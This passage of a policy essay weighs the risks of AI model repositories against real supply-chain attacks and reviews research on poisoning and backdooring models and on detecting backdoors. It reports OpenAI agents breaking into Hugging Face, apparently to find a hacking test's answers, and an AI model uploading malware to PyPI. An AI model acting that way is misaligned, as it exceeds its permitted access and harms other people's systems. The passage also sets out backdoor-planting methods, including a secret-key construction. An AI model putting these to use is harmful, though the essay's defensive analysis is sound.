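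Suppose, as a made-up example, that one rich repository serves everyone and has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year. The alternative is ten poorer repositories that each serve a tenth of users and have a 5% chance. The average user's yearly risk is lower with the rich repository, at 2% rather than 5%, but a break-in there affects everyone. If break-ins at the poorer repositories are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is broken into in a given year, but only about a one in ten trillion chance (0.05^10) that all of them are.

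A company that wants to lower its own average risk should therefore prefer the rich repository. A government has more reason to want several, because it has to keep the whole country from failing at once. Break-ins would not be fully independent, though, because repositories that run the same software share its flaws. Mirrors also copy any bad file the original repository sends them. Signatures expose altered files, which strengthens the case for mirrors.

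A platform can also get money for security without a rich owner. Fastly donates PyPI's infrastructure without owning PyPI, and Nvidia offered Hugging Face $500 million in 2025 for a minority stake. Defenders of the purchase can answer that a donor may stop paying at any time, while an owner who has spent $12.9 billion has a strong reason to protect the site.

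## Where attacks on shared resources have entered

A rich owner can protect a repository against break-ins, but an attacker with an ordinary or stolen account can upload a malicious file without breaking in. How much the owner matters therefore depends partly on how attackers have got in so far.

Each of the four views implies a different pattern of harm. Lohn's case for American and allied distribution would be strongest if hostile governments had tampered with files through repositories they control, while American repositories stayed mostly clean. Remler's case for excluding Chinese models depends on their makers planting something harmful on behalf of a rival state. Engineers who want to check every file expect attackers to impersonate makers or alter their work no matter who runs the platform. Opponents of a single owner expect the most damage when the largest platform fails.

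These attacks all involve tampering. A repository operator that spies on users or cuts off a country's access leaves no malicious file for investigators to find.

### Taking over a trusted project

In 2018 the volunteer behind event-stream, a JavaScript library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of maintaining it and handed it to another volunteer, as Lohn recounts. The new maintainer was an attacker, and on 9 September added a second package containing hidden code, according to *Details about the event-stream incident* by npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. The code worked only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it stole the keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's security team heard about it on 26 November, eleven weeks later. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts downloads of the malicious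 code at 8 million. Nearly all of those copies did nothing, but the code had reached several released versions of the wallet. Snyk traced the change to an account called right9ctrl, and the choice of victims suggests that the motive was theft.

Most later attackers got in with stolen credentials. In another 2018 case that Lohn describes, someone stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a Python library for secure connections, and changed the code to send out users' secret keys.

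In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a library for image recognition, in two rounds. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first tampered with files that the project's automated build system on GitHub was storing for reuse. Later the attacker published more bad releases with an old PyPI token, a kind of stored password, that nobody had revoked. Four releases contained a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were available for more than 12 hours. PyPI found that the attacker had not used any flaw in PyPI itself. The releases in the first round had genuine signed records because the project's own build system had produced them.

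### LiteLLM, twice in one year

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface, so a machine that runs it often holds passwords for several of them. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began in late February, when someone obtained a privileged token from Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. According to SOCRadar, a security company, Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced the stolen credentials but not all at once, and the attackers kept some access. They used it to tamper with Trivy, which LiteLLM relied on, and obtain LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

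LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the attack lasted. Dholakia and Jaff, writing for LiteLLM in *Security Townhall Updates*, put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration fits the download count better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads even if every install had fetched a malicious version, and PyPI estimates that only 40% to 50% of installs fetch the newest version.

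The files were removed within hours, but it took months to find the victims. The FBI issued a notice about the campaign in July, and the names of affected companies came out only in August, according to G DATA (2026), a German security company. Thieves may also wait before using a stolen password, so some of the harm may not have happened yet.

After the March attack, LiteLLM closed the route the attackers had used by switching from a stored PyPI token to trusted publishing. This made little difference, because on 21 October attackers got in again through the system that builds and releases the library. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system sent out a version that stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the victim's machine. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces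 the October attack to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked.

### Thieves who work for a state

In July 2026 Amazon linked four compromises of npm packages to one North Korean group, known as Sapphire Sleet. The attacks involved typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios in March 2026, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says*. Debug, chalk and axios are among the most popular JavaScript libraries. The attack on debug and chalk began with a trusted maintainer's stolen login, according to *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Microsoft blames the same group for the June 2026 attack on Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Windows Report's *Microsoft Links Mastra AI npm Supply Chain Attack* says Microsoft recognised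 a backdoor, servers and techniques from the group's earlier campaigns.

SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet* reports that Amazon has medium confidence in its conclusion. Sapphire Sleet works for the North Korean state but steals cryptocurrency, and Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described the attacks to reporters as "a financially motivated pattern", according to MeriTalk. This makes them hard to classify as either espionage or crime. The debug and chalk attacks looked like ordinary theft for about ten months, until investigators publicly linked them to a government.

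On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's AI software Agent Framework on PyPI, 33 minutes apart. Both versions contained a program that ran whenever the victim started Python, even if the victim never used the framework. It collected passwords and requested new ones from Microsoft's cloud, so replacing the old passwords would not have been enough. As of 18 November, nobody knew how the attackers had gained permission to publish, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

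That program also searched for Hugging Face logins, which would let a thief replace a company's models. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects developers' tokens and attackers use them to put malware into more packages. A weak password at one small project can therefore endanger a large one whose developers don't know the small one exists.

Occasionally the attacker is the package's own maintainer. In November 2024 PyPI investigated aiocpa, a package for a cryptocurrency payment service, and found that its maintainer had added disguised code that sent users' credentials to a chat account.

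### New files under familiar names

An attacker can also reach a project's users without altering the project itself. In 2022 PyTorch's nightly build, an experimental version updated every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and the usual installation tool chose the PyPI package over PyTorch's. Anyone who installed the Linux nightly build this way between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package. If a program loaded it, the package sent login keys and other personal files off the user's computer. PyTorch said that users of its stable versions were not affected.

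The fake package was downloaded more than 2,300 times, according to SC Media. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that its creator later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch renamed its own package and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

Attackers more often upload malicious code under a name close to a real package's and wait for users to mistype. Lohn counts at least 40 such cases on PyPI from 2017 to 2020, including one package that was downloaded over half a million times. In 2016 an undergraduate used the method to get code onto 23 US government accounts and two military ones. Model repositories have the same problem. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face that installed a password stealer on Windows computers. Press reports linked it to Silver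 Fox, a Chinese hacking group, but that link is not evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

AI models have also carried out such attacks. According to G DATA, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while attacking companies. The package was available for less than an hour and infected 15 systems.

Account names create a similar weakness. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If a company deletes its account and a stranger can register the old name, programs that still use the address may receive the stranger's file. A stranger can also exploit a name that no company has ever used. In an experiment, Adrian Wood, a security engineer at Dropbox, registered one that seemed to belong to a well-known brand. Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* reports that engineers from the company then asked to join the account so that they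 could upload their models. Wood could have altered anything they gave him. The experiment suggests that even a company's own staff may not know which account belongs to it.

### Model files that run code

Model files saved in pickle, a common format for Python objects, can run code as soon as a user loads them. In early 2024 the software company JFrog found a model on Hugging Face that used pickle to give attackers full control of the victim's machine, according to Dark Reading. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and offers a safer format, Safetensors, which stores only a model's numbers and a description of them.

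A safer format helps only if the software that loads the model is sound. In 2026 Zafran Security found three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. The library was supposed to refuse unreviewed code unless the user had allowed it, but it checked for this at a different point from where it loaded the code. A carefully prepared repository could get past the check and run whatever code its owner wanted. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that diffusers has about seven million downloads a month. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged.

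Mascellino mentions no victims, so these flaws are evidence of possible attacks, not actual ones. They still matter to the dispute about distributors because an attacker would have entered as a contributor but succeeded through a faulty check that Hugging Face, the distributor, had written.

In the model cases described here, ordinary code packaged with the weights caused the harm or would have caused it. Researchers have put backdoors into weights in laboratory experiments, but none of these attackers is known to have done so. Stealing passwords with ordinary malware is easier and brings immediate gains.

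### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion also began with an upload. By Hugging Face's account, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets on the site to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then gained wider control of that machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. The intruder was a system of AI agents, working without a person directing each step. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's answers.

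Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and read some search records. But they also got into the systems where the company keeps its source code.

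*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked the power to publish one. The agents in this incident wanted answers to a test, whereas an intelligence service with the same access would have had more reason to change a file and to hide the change.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to give an AI model thousands of the intruder's commands. They first tried American models over the internet, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on their own machines. It helped them do in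 hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

This episode is awkward for supporters of a ban on Chinese models, because a Chinese model helped defend the most important American repository. It doesn't refute their case, though, since Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, and an American open-weight model might have done the job too. The company concluded that defenders should choose and vet such a model before they need one, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

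### What the cases add up to

The table sorts sixteen attacks by how the attacker got in and who was behind the attack. Attacks with an obvious financial motive count as criminal even if nobody has named a culprit. The table excludes self-spreading attacks, such as the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025, because each one passes through many projects and would dominate the count.

| How the attacker got in | State-linked | Criminal or other private actor | Unknown or unclear |
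|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of an existing project | typo-crypto, debug and chalk, axios, Mastra | event-stream, Ultralytics, LiteLLM (March 2026) | SSH Decorator, LiteLLM (October 2026), Microsoft Agent Framework |
| Uploaded something new as a contributor | None | PyTorch nightly build, Anthropic's model on PyPI | Malicious pickle model, fake OpenAI tool |
| Made the resource and then turned it against users | None | aiocpa | None |
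| Broke into the repository itself, starting from an upload | None | Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | None |
| Ran the repository and altered files | None | None | None |

Ten of the sixteen attackers took over a project that users already trusted. The other six started by uploading something that the repository accepted. All the attacks took place on npm, PyPI and Hugging Face, which American organisations run, and none of those organisations altered a file in any of them. For the kind of attack that investigators have caught, the security of contributors' accounts has mattered far more than the distributor's nationality.

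Lohn could fairly answer that attackers target the repositories with the most users. Those are American, so they would have the most victims even if they were the safest in the world. He could also point out that some of them respond quickly. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM packages in two and a half hours, helped by 13 user reports, whereas the compromise of event-stream went unnoticed for eleven weeks. But PyPI's speed came from its staff, its reporting tools and outside researchers, and a well-run repository in France could have all of these.

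A ban on Chinese models would have prevented none of the sixteen attacks. The fake OpenAI tool may have come from a Chinese group, but it carried an American company's name. North Korea was behind the four state-linked cases. Its hackers used other people's projects, as one would expect given that few foreigners would download the North Korean government's own software. The table includes no case of the kind Remler worries about, in which a maker has a good product and a hostile government.

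Checking signatures could have exposed the false PyTorch package and the second round of the Ultralytics attack, provided users' software required a record from the right source. It would not have stopped the event-stream or aiocpa attacks, in which the attacker was entitled to publish. Waiting to install new releases would have worked better against the quickest attacks. PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore any release less than three days old, which would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions in March. That delay would not have stopped the event-stream attack, and it holds back security fixes unless developers exempt them. It also depends on someone else inspecting new releases during those three days.

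The breach of Hugging Face is the most important example for opponents of a single owner. Attackers used one malicious dataset to reach the internal systems of a site that millions of people use. No public file is known to have changed, so the breach is better evidence of how far such a failure could spread than of how often that happens.

### Attacks that nobody has found

The table contains only attacks that were discovered. Many of these attackers stole passwords from every machine they reached, and with 119,000 downloads, somebody was likely to notice. The event-stream attacker wrote code that acted only inside one company's software, and stayed hidden for far longer. PyPI also mentions xz-utils, a compression tool in which an attacker hid malicious code inside a file type that people cannot easily read.

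A government that controlled a repository could alter only the copy that one ministry received. No outside researcher would download the bad file, so the attack would probably never reach a public list of incidents. The empty bottom row is therefore good evidence that distributors do not tamper with files on a large scale, but only weak evidence against targeted espionage.

The number of known attacks on each site also depends on how closely people watch it. The companies that found most of these attacks sell security to Western customers and closely monitor npm, PyPI and Hugging Face. They have less reason to monitor Gitee or ModelScope, so a lack of published cases there could mean either that no attacks have happened or that few outsiders have checked.

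Researchers could get better evidence by downloading the same version of Qwen from Hugging Face and ModelScope, from several countries and through different accounts, and comparing the hashes. An unexplained difference would be direct evidence of substitution. A ministry would have to compare its own copy with the others to detect an attack aimed only at it. Researchers could also run the same malware scanners on American and Chinese repositories, and compare how many malicious files each hosts per million downloads and how long those files stay up. If the rates were similar for repositories with similar security, the operator's nationality would matter little for ordinary attacks.

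Espionage is harder to measure, and the decisive evidence would probably come from a leak or a court case, as it did with American surveillance in 2013. A single authenticated order from any government requiring a repository to alter a file would strengthen Lohn's argument more than another dozen cases of stolen passwords could weaken it.

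## Whether poisoned data and backdoored models can be detected

The known attacks through model files relied on ordinary code, but a hostile maker could hide a backdoor in the weights, where a signature would not reveal it. If users could find such backdoors by testing, they would have less need to know who made or delivered a model.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose the program that sorts customer reviews gives each word a number, adds up the numbers in a review, and calls the customer satisfied if the total is above zero and angry otherwise. After training on 10,000 honest reviews, it gives "broken" −3, "refund" −2 and "love" +4. A review that complains of a broken product and demands a refund scores −5, so the program calls the customer angry.

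An attacker now adds 20 angry reviews, which make up 0.2% of the data. The attacker labels them "satisfied" and includes in each one the word "larkspur", which appears in no other review. Training adjusts the numbers until the program's answers match the labels. It can't make "broken" positive without getting many honest reviews wrong, but it can give "larkspur" +6 without affecting any of them. The complaint about the broken product now scores +1 if it includes "larkspur", so the program labels the customer satisfied. Reviews without the word get the same scores as before, so testing the program on honest reviews doesn't expose the attack.

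An inspector could catch this backdoor by looking for rare words with large numbers. A neural network has no such list to check, because it spreads what it learns over millions or billions of weights. Testing every possible trigger also becomes impractical as triggers get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. The trigger could also be a topic or a style of writing.

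Anyone who can edit the finished file can write +6 next to "larkspur" without poisoning the data. An outsider who can only slip examples into the data has less freedom than the maker, which affects what a defender can find.

### From road signs to the open web

*BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, demonstrated a backdoor in a network that classified American road signs. The network classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, but classified signs without the sticker normally. The researchers then retrained the network for Swedish signs, as a developer might do with a downloaded model. The backdoor trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

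Someone checking that training data could have noticed the wrong labels on the stop signs. *Poison Frogs* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, described an attack that needs no wrong labels. They altered a picture of a frog so slightly that people still saw a frog, but the network processed it much like one particular picture of an aeroplane. After training on the altered picture, which was still correctly labelled as a frog, the network mistook that aeroplane for a frog. One poisoned picture could be enough when a developer retrained only the last part of an existing network. When the developer trained the whole network, the attack took about 50 poisoned pictures.

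In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could cheaply get such pictures into other people's data. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. Checking each picture against a published hash would expose the swap, but it would also reject pictures that a website had only resized.

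### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data. That would make the largest models the hardest to poison, since even 0.01% of their training text is a great deal of writing. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

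Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

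The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train a 600-million-parameter model. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the training data, as one earlier study assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

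The planted behaviour was very limited, since an attacker could use gibberish to disrupt a service but not to steal anything. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during training. In smaller experiments they made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so that a model meant to refuse harmful requests complied when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. None of this establishes that 250 web pages could make a model write insecure code for a particular ministry. The largest model in the study was also less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.

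The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, whereas a developer's filters might well have removed pages that ended in hundreds of random tokens. A more careful attacker, though, would write normal-looking text. The result still weakens the idea that an American model is safe because its maker is trustworthy. American and Chinese developers both collect text from the open web, so an outsider could poison the training data of either.

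### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence models through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. They republish material from Russian state media and friendly influencers, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites may not be meant for human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had already warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots.

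NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in a Harvard journal, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of their answers repeated the disinformation. Eight percent of the answers referred to Kremlin-linked websites, and most of those warned that the source was unverified or disputed. The two studies used different sets of chatbots, so the choice of systems and questions may explain part of the gap.

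Neither figure shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and may repeat a story they have just found. The Harvard study attributes its findings to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so poor ones fill the search results. Lawfare describes how a false story repeated on many fringe sites can reach chatbots this way even if nobody aimed it at them. In such cases the model's weights might be sound, and the remedy would be better search.

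There is better evidence that the network's pages reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and found further signs that models had trained on them. But a model can train on a false story without later repeating it. Researchers could measure the pages' effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with the pages and one without, and questioning both with web search turned off.

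A set of 250 documents can plant a backdoor, while millions of articles have no clear effect. This is probably because nothing else in the training data contradicts what an invented trigger phrase should do, whereas a large amount of accurate reporting contradicts a false story about Ukraine.

### What the TrojAI programme found

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, spent several years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. Its testers trained large numbers of models, hid backdoors in some, and ran competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies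 in a model's numerical weights, and worked best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It is slower, but remained more effective as models grew.

The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best trigger-inversion detectors scored 0.91 on image classifiers in June 2020 and 1.00 on language models in April 2024, but only 0.71 on a set of network-security models in February 2024.

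BAIT, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, was one of the winners on language models. It looks for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to respond to a trigger with "Click this link for more information". The training links these words so strongly that if the scanner supplies "Click", the model tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for one that leads to a suspiciously predictable sentence. In the team's tests on 125 models, its average score was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

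That perfect score on language models depended on how reliable the backdoors were, and those in the competition worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the four best detectors on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, some did much worse, and the worst did little better than chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had hardly affected detection. The language-model result is more worrying because an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly doesn't need a backdoor that works every time.

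False alarms were a persistent problem because ordinary models contain flaws that look like backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. In object-detection models, a suitable patch could cause errors more than half the time even when nobody had planted a backdoor. A bank might want to know about such a weakness, since criminals could exploit it too, but the alarm is not evidence that the model's maker was dishonest.

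Detectors also tended to work best on models like those their designers had practised on. The programme barely covered models with more than seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues call the largest language models an "unsolved security challenge".

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors, as long as some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

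One of their theorems applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but only if the inspector is limited to sending it inputs and reading the answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers can construct digital signatures from any such function. The dishonest company builds a signature check into the model, so that the model changes its answer whenever one part of the application is a valid signature for the rest. The bank can't forge a signature, so it will never come across an application that triggers the backdoor. An inspector who can read the weights still can't find such an application, but might notice the signature check.

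Another theorem covers an inspector who has the complete model and its training data, and still cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer:

| Type of network | What must be hard to solve |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, which uses cosines | Worst-case problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions |
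| Random ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero | Finding a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random network, in the average case |

In both cases the dishonest trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method calls for. The inspector must also finish in polynomial time, meaning the work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

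The cosine network shows how the trick works. It classifies an input x by the sign of a weighted sum:

h(x) = sign[ Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ]

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random. A dishonest one chooses a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. To an inspector without k, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers, and one who could tell the difference could also solve the lattice problem.

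Goldwasser and colleagues summarise their findings as "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but they proved something narrower for an inspector who can read the weights. Qwen has many layers, and its makers trained all of them by gradient descent, the usual method of repeatedly changing the weights to reduce errors. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a fully hidden backdoor can survive that process. They proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but scanners could still find most of the backdoors that attackers actually use.

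A more encouraging result, proved in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), is that an attacker who can only poison data cannot plant a rule for what counts as a trigger if that rule is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof assumes that the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, and that the defender has the weights and equally many labelled examples. Because the training process must have learned the rule from the poisoned examples, the defender can learn it by repeating the process. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

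The defender in this proof already has inputs that set off the backdoor, which someone checking a newly downloaded model would usually lack. Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger rule and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a backdoor. It doesn't conflict with Goldwasser's theorems, because the dishonest company in her example controls the random numbers or the weights. The two papers suggest that a malicious maker is more dangerous than a stranger who poisons web pages, which supports Remler's attention to who makes a model.

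### How well the newest scanners work

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models memorising some of their training examples. Backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the scanner gives a model only the special markers that normally open a conversation, the model may continue with pieces of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether any of these pieces draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable, as a real trigger does. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

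According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed answer, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a 10% false-alarm rate would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, and a spy would probably prefer that kind. It still recovered a working trigger in most of six such models.

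In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised poison. They instead take a public model that they assume is clean, train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then compare the two models on a wider collection of prompts. Since the ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor, the imitation never learns it, and the models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort when prompts expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter, and prompts of that kind stood out clearly in the comparison.

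This method can also detect political censorship, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. But it only ranks prompts by how suspicious they are, so a person still has to decide whether the top-ranked prompts reveal anything. It also depends on the collection of prompts containing something close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately included a few such prompts.

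Other scanners examine how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that its detector caught every backdoor tested. At first the detector also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained more slowly than the models used to set the alarm threshold. A correction removed both false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that could label clean models "suspicious". Its early versions flagged such things as a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text.

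Customers who use a model through an API can't see its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that doesn't require them. It feeds each of the model's answers back as the next prompt, in the hope that one will contain the trigger. The method found triggers more often than repeating the same prompt did, but it produced two false alarms on clean models.

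| Scanner | What it needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The model file | 36 of 41 models with fixed answers | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The weights and clean models for comparison | All 50 models in one run | 0 of 6 clean models after correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Only the model's answers | In 2.16% of attempts | In 0.17% of attempts |

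The percentages in the last row are for single attempts, but a tester can make many. If attempts were independent, a tester who made 100 would find the trigger about 89% of the time and get a false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a repository than for a user checking one model. If 300 of the 3 million models on Hugging Face had backdoors, a scanner that found 88% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 264 backdoored models and about 30,000 clean ones. A bank that wants to use one model can investigate a single alarm, but a repository could not investigate more than 30,000 by hand.

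Users can also monitor a running model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which probes detected when a backdoor became active with an AUC above 0.99, without having been shown the trigger or the harmful behaviour. TrojAI's testers did train their probes on examples of the trigger. These probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's chosen answer came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come later. A good probe could block a harmful reply even if no one had found the trigger beforehand, but researchers had planted all these backdoors for study.

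### What retraining and filtering remove

A user who can't find a backdoor might still remove it by training the model further. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic work in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Haselhorst and colleagues report that adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, can teach a model to hide its trigger better. A newer method applies a similar technique to the model's internal activity, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

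A backdoor is easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. One TrojAI team reconstructed triggers from text models and used them to cut the backdoors' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Cruder methods can damage the model. In a test on image classifiers, deleting selected weights reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 71% and still left backdoors working 24% of the time. Another method, which corrected the model's internal activity, left accuracy at 96% and backdoors working 7% of the time, but it had first learned from 288 other networks, half of them backdoored. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

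In theory, a malicious maker can block retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent cannot change it. However, a developer would probably become suspicious of a model that never changed. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to each input, which disrupts backdoors that depend on very small changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

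Filtering tries to remove poisoned data before it reaches the model. A developer can look for examples with the wrong labels, or for groups of examples that the model processes unusually. Someone who only downloads the finished model usually can't do this. Filtering would also miss the fully hidden backdoors in Goldwasser's theorem, because the training data there is clean.

### What would settle the dispute

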